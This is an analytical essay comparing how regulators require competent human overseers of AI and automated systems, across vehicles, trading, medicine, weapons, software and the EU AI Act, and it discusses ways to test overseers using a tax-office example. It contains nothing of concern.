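These features fit into the cap on expected harm. Harm that nobody can undo counts as a larger loss, and the cap should be lower if the people at risk have not agreed. Both raise the detection rate that an operator needs. Outputs that are hard to check, and systems that act quickly, lower the rate that any operator can achieve. Comparing the two rates gives a rough prediction of what a sensible rule would look like:

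- If the required rate is low, the rule can leave the matter to the user.
- If the required rate is high and a skilled person can achieve it, the rule should make individuals qualify.
- If the required rate is high and nobody can achieve it, the rule should apply to the system and the organisation.

In the tax office, the $10 cap requires a clerk to catch 95 per cent of the better model's errors on $20,000 returns. If the clerk had two seconds per return and caught 30 per cent, better qualifications probably wouldn't raise the catch rate enough. To meet the cap, the model's error rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.07 per cent, or one error in 1,400 returns.

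### Driverless vehicles in Germany

Germany sets unusually detailed qualifications for the people who oversee driverless vehicles. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a federal ordinance last amended in May 2026, requires the supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a subject such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, and to complete the manufacturer's course on that vehicle. The supervisor must also have a driving licence for that class of vehicle and no more than three penalty points.

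The supervisor needs a degree but may use assistants without one if they have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train the assistants at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated breakdowns. The ordinance does not prescribe such a test for the supervisor.

In its response to the draft ordinance, *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), the German digital industry association Bitkom criticised a proposed requirement that assistants, too, have formal technical or academic training. Bitkom argued that this would make it harder to hire skilled staff without making the vehicles any safer. The ordinance now accepts experience instead. Its yearly test is also better evidence of what an assistant would do when a vehicle breaks down than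 a degree is, although it cannot cover failures the manufacturer has not anticipated.

The sanction for lacking qualified staff falls on the company. A vehicle may run only in an area that the local authority has approved, and the authority grants approval only if the company has qualified staff. It must withdraw the approval if it learns that the company no longer has them. The Federal Motor Transport Authority separately approves the vehicle after examining the manufacturer's safety plan and test scenarios. It must also approve any later changes, including changes to the driving software, before they are used.

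The supervisor's main decisions come after the vehicle has put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping. Before letting it continue, the supervisor must find out why this happened and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect was the cause, the supervisor must take over the driving until someone repairs the defect.

### Securities trading in the United States

Trading algorithms can place thousands of orders before a person has read one, so American rules apply to the people who design the algorithms. People at brokerage firms must register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they direct or supervise this work from day to day. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, approved the rule in April 2016. FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves,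 announced it in *Regulatory Notice 16-21*, and it took effect on January 30, 2017. The rule applies whether or not the algorithm uses AI.

To register, they have to pass the Series 57 examination, the National Law Review reported. According to an earlier article in the same publication, the examination and the continuing education that follows cover basic duties under securities regulation. This knowledge helps people foresee some harms. A talented programmer who doesn't know that it is illegal to place orders she means to cancel might write an algorithm that does this because it makes money.

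Passing an examination does not show that an operator can find a fault in the code or stop an algorithm that has gone wrong. In August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, so that server ran an old function. Knight had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Before the market opened, its systems also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

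The accident happened before the registration rule, but a Series 57 certificate probably wouldn't have prevented it anyway. A second technician or an automatic limit on the firm's orders might have. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a separate rule that requires firms with direct market access to have such controls.

### Medicine

Medical regulators have mostly extended the existing duties of licensed doctors to cover AI rather than create a new qualification. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, published *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The document holds doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI system's advice, and treats failing to apply human judgement to the output as a breach of professional duty. It is guidance, and each state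 board decides how to use it.

Ahpra, the agency that regulates health practitioners in Australia, gives more specific guidance on AI. It tells practitioners to read at least the product information, including what the tool is for, which patients the developer tested it on and where it should not be used. This duty applies even if Australia's medical device regulator has approved the tool. Practitioners should also involve patients in the decision to use a tool that needs the patients' personal data. A doctor who followed this advice would have asked where Epic had tested its sepsis model, but could hardly have repeated the Michigan study alone.

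Neither body sets an examination on AI. A doctor who relies on a tool carelessly may face discipline or a lawsuit, but usually only after a patient has been harmed.

American law regulates medical software partly according to how easily clinicians can check its output. Since 2016, it has exempted some software for clinicians from regulation as a device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under FDA guidance from 2022, urgency also counted against an exemption, because a clinician in a hurry has less time to consider other information. The agency loosened its guidance in January 2026, but the independent review condition still applies because it is in the statute.

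Medicine also has systems that require very little skill to operate. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it in primary care clinics with operators who had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. The operators had to take a usable photograph, not judge the diagnosis. This low skill requirement is reasonable because the trial measured the system's accuracy with similar operators, on the only task clinics would use it for. The next screening may also catch disease that the system misses.

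### Weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The armed services must certify that operators have trained in what a system can do and how to use it lawfully. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to interfere with it. The directive sets no minimum qualification or pass mark, and no outside body examines the operators.

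The requirements for the weapon itself are more elaborate. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the services use them. They must confirm, among other things, that tests were realistic and that adequate training exists. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in urgent cases. The review also does not apply to some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that intercept attacks on a ship or base when there is little time to react. This exemption covers only systems that fire at objects, not people.

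The directive also allows for some errors, since it calls for the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. This resembles a cap on expected harm, except that the organisation using the weapon decides what is acceptable.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that it is deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. This makes it hard to derive a test of operator competence from the directive. For example, the manufacturer of the Altius drone says the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but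 the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided on each attack. An operator who makes that decision has to be able to judge a target, while one who only watches mainly has to notice when to stop the drone.

These rules may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rewrite is due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In April, the Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human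 is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

AI projects can also fall short of the Pentagon's guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 current AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The group that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The survey was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo that is less binding than the directive.

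### Software

LLVM is a free collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run. Anyone may propose a change. Under LLVM's January 2026 policy on AI tools, contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking others to look at it. They count as the author and should be able to answer questions about the work. The policy bars agents that post to the project without human approval. It also bars the use of AI tools on the easy tasks that LLVM sets aside for newcomers to learn from.

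Maintainers, who look after the code, test a contributor's understanding during review, for example by asking why a loop stops where it does. A contributor who replies only by pasting in the chatbot's next answer shows that she doesn't understand her own change. If maintainers think a contribution takes more time than it is worth, they can ask her to make it smaller or more useful, and eventually moderators can close the discussion.

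The rule protects maintainers' time at least as much as it protects users. An AI system can write a long patch in a minute, but a maintainer may need an afternoon to review it. LLVM therefore asks contributors to do some of the checking they would otherwise leave to volunteers. Gentoo, a version of Linux, instead banned AI-written contributions in 2024 because of concerns about quality, copyright and ethics.

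The Pentagon has adopted similar rules for its own software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. Developers remain fully accountable for AI-written code and must treat it as unverified, and a human must approve AI-written changes that affect security or safety. As MeriTalk describes it, the instruction requires careful review but does not specify what qualifications the reviewer needs.

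### What the developers' contracts require

The developers of general-purpose models also set a standard through their terms of use. The Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025 has extra requirements for fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance. If a customer uses the model for advice or decisions that directly affect consumers, a qualified professional in that field must review the result before it becomes final, and the customer must tell consumers that AI was involved. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids tailored advice "that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

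Both rules are closer to the strict view than many countries' laws are, because they require a person who could have done the work. But neither developer tests that person. A developer can suspend a customer's account, but it usually can't see whether the tax office's reviewer has a qualification or spent more than ten seconds on the return. The policies also mostly don't cover personal use, such as a taxpayer asking a chatbot about her own mileage, because she isn't advising anyone else.

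A powerful customer may refuse the developer's terms. In early 2026, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic after the company rejected changes to its contract. The changes would have removed safeguards against using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

### The rules compared

| Field | Who must qualify | In what | How it is tested | Without it |
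|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles, Germany | Technical supervisor and assistants | Engineering or experience, and the particular vehicle | Degree and manufacturer's course; yearly practical test for assistants | The company gets no permit or loses it |
| Securities trading, US | Designers of algorithms and their supervisors | Securities rules | Series 57 examination | The person may not do this work at the firm |
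| Medicine, US and Australia | Treating clinician | Medicine, and the tool's uses and limits | Medical licensing, with no separate AI test | Discipline or liability, usually after harm |
| Weapons, US | Operators and commanders | The system's limits and the law of war | The services' own training and certification | No approval for most autonomous weapons, barring a waiver |
| Software, LLVM | Contributor | The code submitted | Questions during review | Maintainers turn the change down |
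| Developers' usage policies | Professional who reviews the advice | The field concerned | No test by the developer | The customer may lose access |

### Whether risk explains the differences

The next table rates the decisions in each field on the four features. Some ratings are debatable, and two fields have more than one row because the same rule covers very different decisions.

| Decision | Easy to check? | Can harm be undone? | Too fast for a person? | Did those at risk agree? | Predicted rule applies to |
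|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a moving car | No | Often not | Yes | Pedestrians did not | System and organisation |
| Restarting a stopped car | Mostly | Often not | No | Pedestrians did not | Individual |
| Placing orders by algorithm | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | System and organisation |
| Diagnosing with AI advice | Sometimes | Often not | Rarely | Partly | Individual |
| Attacking with an autonomous weapon | Rarely | No | Often | No | System and organisation |
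| Accepting ordinary code | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly | User |
| Accepting safety-critical code | With effort | Often not | No | Rarely | Individual |

Germany's rules for vehicles fit the prediction well. The authorities approve the car for split-second decisions and require a qualified person for slow ones. Medicine fits too, including the exception for retinal screening, where a well-tested system replaces the operator's judgement. LLVM fits as long as a change is easy to reverse. The proposed American rules for drones and reactors, which relax individual licensing where the machine or the company controls the danger, also go in the predicted direction.

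Securities trading fits only in part. As predicted, firms must have automatic controls on their orders, but the features don't explain why designers must also pass an examination in securities law. An individual test might make sense for designers because design is slow and easy to check, but one would then expect the test to cover testing and installing software, which went wrong at Knight.

As predicted, the weapons directive puts most of its detailed demands on the system and the organisation. But its standard is weaker than predicted, even though harm from weapons is the least reversible and the people at risk have agreed to nothing. The department that wants the weapon also approves it, whereas a German bus company can't waive the rules on its own technical supervisor, however urgently it needs to run the bus.

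Safety-critical software is the clearest exception to the pattern. Most countries let anyone write the code that controls a medical device or a power station, even though a fault in it can kill and finding the fault takes skill. Given those features, we would expect programmers to need a qualification. Where regulators intervene, they usually examine the product or the company's procedures instead of the programmer.

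### Whether history explains them better

Each mismatch has a plausible historical explanation. FINRA was already registering human traders when algorithms took over much of their work, and it extended the same examination to the people who design the algorithms, which would explain why the test covers trading rules and not software. Armed forces have long trained and certified their own personnel, and no outside body can license a soldier. Programming never became a licensed profession. The council that prepares licensing examinations for American engineers introduced one in software engineering in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

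These explanations are easy to invent after the fact, so it helps to compare places with similar risks but different histories. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required remote operators to have the right class of driving licence and complete the company's training, but not to have an engineering degree. A car stopped at a junction is about as dangerous in San Francisco as in Hamburg, so Germany's requirement probably partly reflects its general reliance on formal qualifications. The German ordinance also requires the people responsible for maintaining the vehicles to have passed a master craftsman's examination or to hold an equivalent qualification.

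Tax returns are a still better comparison. In Germany, generally only tax advisers who have passed a state examination and a few other authorised groups may prepare returns for the public. In most American states, anybody with an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may do so for a fee. In 2011 the IRS tried to require many preparers to pass a competence test, but in *Loving v IRS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that an 1884 law about people who represent others before the Treasury did not give the agency this power. American preparers do not have to pass the test because of the law's wording, although a wrong deduction causes their clients no less trouble than it causes German taxpayers.

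History and risk are hard to separate completely because older licences also responded to danger. Many governments licensed doctors because bad treatment could kill patients, who could not judge it for themselves, and both reasons still apply when a doctor uses AI. Five fields are also too few to show how much each explanation contributes, but the comparisons suggest that risk influences how strict the rules are overall, while history has more influence on who must qualify and in what. Law is another example of history's influence, since courts have judged lawyers' AI research under their existing duties.

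The older rules also affect what the developers' contracts require. OpenAI's policy depends on whether advice requires a licence, so using a model to draft the same tax return may require a licensed professional's involvement in Germany but not in most of the United States. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by referring to the field and to a "qualified professional", but where no licence exists, the tax office has to decide what "qualified" means. The clerk who has just finished a course on AI might then count as qualified, even though he doesn't know the commuting rule.

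## Whether competence can be tested and required by law

A developer's contract can let a tax office decide who counts as qualified, but a law needs a more definite standard so that a regulator can tell whether the office has broken it. The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers for some systems but sets no exam or pass mark, so deployers and regulators have to work out how an overseer could show competence.

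### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The Act's oversight rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first covers particular uses in fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management, as listed in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The second is mainly safety-related AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Drafting clients' tax returns is not a listed use. The tax office would have a high-risk system, however, if it used AI to rank applicants for clerk jobs, because the list includes choosing between job applicants.

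Article 14 puts a duty on the developer, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision, the design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
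- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The developer has to make all this possible but cannot ensure that the overseer does it. Even if the ranking system came with a warning that it underrates people with gaps in their careers, the manager who reviews the ranking might never read it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since even doctors with 20 hours of AI training did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

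Article 26(2) deals with the manager herself. It requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. But the article specifies no qualification and does not define "necessary". It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The office could appoint an occupational psychologist or a clerk with a day's training, and try to defend either choice.

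The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person caught 70 per cent of false matches and their errors were independent, the two together would catch 91 per cent. But both look at the same two faces and know that the system found a match, so they will probably miss many of the same false matches.

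None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text of a law that amends the Act, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products. The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Developers may also keep selling a system that was on the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new requirements, until they significantly change its design.

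### The weaker duty of AI literacy

Until then, the Act's main general rule on competence is Article 4, which covers every deployer, including the tax office. The 2024 version, as published by DATUREX, a data protection firm in Dresden, required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced this wording when it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but the new article explicitly does not require them to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

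The European Commission had wanted to go further. In November 2025, its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to drop the duty on companies and have the Commission and member states encourage literacy instead. The Commission argued that the duty was ineffective because one solution could not suit every kind of company, and that it added to companies' costs, especially for small firms. It also argued that companies should make literacy a priority whether or not the law required it. Deployers of high-risk systems, it pointed out, would still have to train their staff.

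A negotiating table from May 2026 sets out how the European Parliament and Council responded. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, accepted the change from duty to encouragement. It stressed in its draft that companies would still have duties under other provisions, such as Article 26(2). Parliament agreed that a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy did not suit every company, but it kept a milder duty to support literacy. It also wanted the Commission to explain how companies could comply, because small firms found compliance particularly hard. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and the final law follows that position on the main point.

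The Commission's argument about a single solution is weak, because the original article already required companies to consider their employees' knowledge and experience and the context of use. Its cost argument is more plausible but hard to assess. The estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million cover the whole package of amendments, and the Commission did no formal impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

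The new wording does not resolve a better objection to the old duty, which is that a small office could not know when its clerks' literacy was "sufficient". It mainly makes the duty harder to break. Under the old version, an authority could have asked whether the clerks knew enough. Now it can ask little more than whether the office took suitable measures, and a suitable course would count even if a clerk learned nothing from it.

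The practical loss may still be small. The Act's definition of AI literacy, in Eduverse's copy, does not mention knowledge of the field, and there is little evidence that general courses on AI help people catch errors. The Council's argument that other duties remain has a larger gap. Article 26(2) does not protect the nurse with two employers, because the system that drafts her return is not high-risk. The AI Act therefore does not specifically require the office to give her return to a clerk who knows the commuting rule.

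### Checklists and experiments

Even where Article 26(2) applies, an auditor needs a way to decide whether an overseer is competent. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments.

A checklist turns the law into items an auditor can tick off, such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Such a list is cheap to use, but a manager who approves every ranking without reading it could meet all three requirements. A longer list would be of limited help. Langer and colleagues point out that auditors could add requirements without end, such as particular skills or a maximum length for each shift.

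In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. Researchers could also compare two ways of organising the work, such as giving overseers different explanations of the outputs. Such experiments would measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require people trained in psychology or a related field, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Results from one use of AI may also not apply to another, since supervising a vehicle demands long concentration, while supervising a hiring system may require moral judgement.

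Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. The manager who approves everything would clearly pass, so high stakes would be a better reason to require an experiment than an unclear checklist result.

Some duties also have no agreed right answer to test against. The office might want its ranking system to shortlist equal shares of men and women, or to be equally accurate for each sex, and it may be impossible to do both. An overseer who corrects the ranking to meet one standard may fail a test that uses the other.

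Langer and colleagues expect vague law to discourage some small businesses from using AI because they cannot tell whether they comply. The same vagueness could let other companies justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. Standards bodies are working on more precise requirements, but a standard that only lengthens the checklist would not prevent companies from doing this.

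### A test with planted errors

Most entries on a tax return have a right answer, so the office could test its clerk more simply. Someone could put known errors into a set of drafts and count how many he catches when he reviews them. If he catches 18 of 20, his measured detection rate is 90 per cent, exactly what the $10 cap on expected harm requires with the original model.

Twenty errors are too few to show that the clerk meets the cap. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of errors he catches runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. If his true rate were 70 per cent, clients would lose an average of $30 per return, three times the cap.

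A pass mark of 18 would also sort clerks badly. A clerk with a true rate of 75 per cent would pass about one time in 11, and a clerk with a true rate of 90 per cent would fail about one time in three.

If each catch is independent, a clerk with a true detection rate *d* catches all of *n* planted errors with probability *dⁿ*. For a perfect score to show with 95 per cent confidence that a clerk meets the required rate, the office needs to plant enough errors that a clerk at exactly that rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching them all. The table applies this to the rates that the cap requires.

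| Use | Required detection rate | Planted errors to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | 0.50 | 5 |
| Original model | 0.90 | 29 |
| Better model, $20,000 errors | 0.95 | 59 |
| Original model, $20,000 errors | 0.99 | 299 |

A low threshold is therefore easier to certify than a high one. Even a clerk who catches 95 per cent of errors would catch all 29 planted errors only about 23 per cent of the time. To test such a clerk fairly, the office would have to allow some misses, which would require planting more errors.

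Testing the clerk on many errors is slow and expensive if the test resembles his real work. The original model makes an error in one draft in 20, and he reviews 20 drafts a day, so a realistic test contains one error per working day. A test with 20 errors would take 20 days and $8,000 of his time, and one with 299 would take more than a year. The office could shorten the test by putting an error in every second draft, but he would soon notice and check more carefully than usual.

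It could instead plant errors in his ordinary work. Airport software similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. Before the return went out, the office would have to remove every planted error he missed. It would also have to count the correct entries he changed, because a clerk who rejected every draft would catch all 20 errors.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Suppose 15 of the 20 are wrong sums and five are misapplied rules, like the nurse's commuting costs. The clerk catches all the sums and three of the five misapplied rules, for his score of 90 per cent. If four in five of the system's real errors are misapplied rules, his detection rate in practice is only 68 per cent. A tester who does not know the commuting rule will also not think to plant that error.

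The office could reuse real errors in the test, after finding them by fully reworking a random sample of returns. That would bring the test closer to practice but leave out any error that the person who reworked the returns also missed. For predictions of who will cheat next year, the office cannot plant errors until it knows which predictions were wrong.

The result can also go out of date when the developer updates the model, because the new version may make different kinds of errors. Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to retest after updates or staff changes. If a test takes a month and the developer updates the system every month, the result may be out of date as soon as it is ready. Planting errors continuously avoids starting a new test each time, but with only a few errors a week, a decline in performance would take longer to detect.

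A regulator could get more reliable figures by testing the office instead of the individual. If ten clerks each faced 20 planted errors and together caught 180 of the 200, the interval would narrow to about 85 to 93 per cent. This figure would help the regulator judge how well the office protects its clients, but would be much less useful for judging any one clerk. Article 26(2) concerns the people assigned to oversight, so it does not require an office-wide figure, but a future law could. An office with one clerk would still have too few results for a reliable figure unless it pooled them with those of similar offices.

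Regulators can also use system logs, which are easier to obtain. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs show that a manager approved 400 rankings in an hour, she did not read the applications. Logs of slow, apparently careful work prove much less, because a manager may read every application and still miss the errors.

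### Standards that companies apply to themselves

Two voluntary standards cover AI systems of any risk level, so the tax office could adopt them for its drafts. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must decide what competence people need if their work affects how its AI performs, and ensure that they have it through education, training or experience. Where necessary, it must fill gaps and check whether its measures worked, and it must keep documents as evidence. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

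The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is looser. It asks organisations to define, assess and document processes for making operators proficient with a system's performance and trustworthiness. Its companion playbook suggests that organisations develop their own procedures for certifying people to operate a system in a defined setting. NIST does not certify organisations that follow the framework.

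As written, both go further than the new Article 4 because they call for some assessment of the results. A record of how people did on planted errors would be good evidence under either. But ISO/IEC 42001 also accepts education and experience, and years of experience are only a rough guide to how many errors a person catches. The organisation decides how much competence is necessary. An office that sets low requirements for its clerks can therefore document that they meet them and pass the audit, and a client who sees the certificate will not learn what share of errors the clerks catch.

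### Promises to pay

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, September 2026) presents a formal model that starts from the same difficulty. A regulator can see that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could overturn a wrong output when it matters. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. Bauer proposes a contract in which the company promises to pay an agreed sum if its work fails. The "penalties" in the model are these sums, not fines under the AI Act.

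In the model, a company sells work produced by AI and promises to pay clients if the work fails. A human overseer can sometimes save the work when the AI fails, so companies with capable overseers pay out less often and can afford to promise larger payments than companies whose oversight is only nominal. Clients can therefore infer from a large enough promise that the oversight is real.

The promised sum must be large because clients cannot prove every failure. If *v* is the value at stake and *θ* is the chance that a client can prove a failure, the sum must be at least *v*/*θ* to cover her loss on average. Suppose the office sells AI-drafted advice on whether to close a business, and bad advice costs a client $20,000. If clients can prove half of the failures, the office must promise at least $40,000. Clients who check the advice with an AI system built on the same underlying model may miss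 the same errors, and if that lowers *θ* to 0.4, the minimum rises to $50,000.

The company must also be able to pay the promised sum, and a court must be willing to enforce it. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, English courts may enforce a sum above the client's actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that keeping human oversight effective could be such an interest. In the model, courts recognise this interest only if promises separate companies with good oversight from the others. But promises can do this only if companies and clients already expect courts to enforce large sums.

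This circularity can produce two stable outcomes. In the first, courts award only actual losses and clients learn nothing from the promises. In the second, courts enforce larger sums and clients can learn something from the promises. With Bauer's figures for England, the dividing line is an expected award of about 1.77 times the loss. Expectations move towards the second outcome above that line and back to the first below it. In the United States and Austria, only the first outcome is stable. If insurers withdrew enough AI cover for long enough, expected awards in England could fall below the line, and they would probably stay there long after the insurers returned.

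These results depend on the strong assumptions that companies always promise the largest sum courts might allow, and that courts either enforce it in full or reduce it to the actual loss. Bauer chose the figures to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from contract data, and knows of no court that has recognised oversight as a legitimate interest. A computer program checked part of the mathematics, which shows that those conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that judges behave this way. The model excludes work whose correctness clients can check conclusively, such as the sums on a tax return. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and publishes a book that draws on this research.

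The simpler idea behind the model is still useful. A company that knows its overseers are good should be more willing to promise compensation, so a client can learn something about them by asking for that promise. A refusal is harder to interpret, because even a small office with excellent clerks might refuse to promise $40,000 if one claim could bankrupt it.

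## When deployment becomes irresponsible

The tax office may have been wrong to use the system at all, even if it promised to compensate clients for mistakes. People who call a deployment irresponsible may mean that it turned out badly, that the deployer was careless to start it, or that the deployer continued after warning signs. These judgements require different evidence, and one can apply without the others.

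### Three judgements about one deployment

Suppose the head of the office tests the system on returns from the office's clients, finds that the clerk catches 90 per cent of its errors, and starts using it. In April the clerk misses an error in a return and a client loses $2,000. The office owes her the money, but the decision to deploy was reasonable. Some errors were always going to get through, and the head had good evidence that they would be rare.

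Whether the head was careless depends on what they knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, before the system drafted its first return. A head who never asked whether the clerk knew the commuting rule was careless, even if no nurse became a client that year. Clifford likewise blamed a shipowner whose unsound ship came home safely.

Whether continuing is irresponsible depends on what the head has learned since deployment. If several nurses complain about their deductions and the head does nothing, the office becomes irresponsible even if it began carefully. Stopping at the first complaint can still limit the damage from a careless start. Critics who already know about the harm tend to think its cause was obvious all along, so it helps to ask what evidence the deployer had on a particular date.

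The head can also decide in advance how many complaints count as a warning. Suppose the office releases 500 returns in a season, and clients notice and report one wrong return in five. If 0.5 per cent of returns are wrong, which is just within the office's $10 cap on expected harm, the office should expect 2.5 wrong returns and half a complaint on average. Three or more justified complaints would then arrive by chance only about one time in 70. If the clerk were catching none of the original model's errors, about 25 returns would be wrong, and three or more complaints would arrive about 88 per cent of the time. It would therefore be sensible to suspend the system after three justified complaints.

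Three complaints are too many to wait for when the group is small. If 20 of the clients are nurses with two employers and the office is within the cap, the chance of even one justified complaint from them is only 2 per cent. Clients also don't complain about errors that please them, such as a deduction that is too large, so the office still has to rework a sample of returns.

### Five tests for a deployer

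Each position on operator competence suggests a question a deployer could ask before starting, and again whenever the model, clients or work changes. The table applies these questions to three uses in the tax office: simple returns, the returns of nurses with two employers, and predictions of who will cheat next year.

| Test | Position it comes from | One-payslip returns | Nurses with two employers | Predictions of cheating |
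|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the deployer name the main failures and who would bear them? | Strict view | Yes: wrong sums and old rates, borne by the client | Only if someone knows the commuting rule | Partly: honest taxpayers, but perhaps not which ones |
| Can someone detect those failures at a sufficient rate? | Graduated standard | Yes, the clerk | The tax lawyer can, the clerk can't | Not before the audits |
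| Can someone stop the system and undo its effects in time? | Reliance on system and organisation | Yes, by holding or amending returns | Only once someone notices | Yes for opening a file, often not for withholding a refund |
| Is there evidence of performance in this use? | Tested performance | Yes, from reworked returns | Too few in the sample | Misleading if audits cover only flagged taxpayers |
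| Is it better than the real alternative, including not deploying? | Open access | Probably | Not if the lawyer could do the return | Possibly, if the alternative is a hunch |

The office could responsibly use the system for the simple returns. It should not release the nurses' drafts until the lawyer reviews them or the clerk learns the rule. It could use the predictions to choose which files to open, but using them to withhold refunds would fail at least the second and third tests.

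The last test is easy to abuse because the head chooses what to compare the system with. If the only alternative considered is the clerk drafting the nurse's return by hand, the system may look no worse, since the clerk might make the same mistake himself. A fair comparison also includes sending the return to the lawyer and telling the nurse to go elsewhere.

A deployment doesn't have to do equally well on every test. Operators of the retinal screening system that the FDA authorised could not detect a wrong diagnosis, but a trial had measured the system's performance with similar operators. Strong trial evidence can make up for operators' weakness at detecting errors, and an office needs less evidence for actions it can easily reverse. It is harder to make up for not knowing the likely failures, because an office head who cannot name them doesn't know what the clerk should look for, which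 effects the office may have to undo, or what a trial should measure.

### Rules that say when to stop

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions describe. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. In that case, they must also tell the developer or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the developer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

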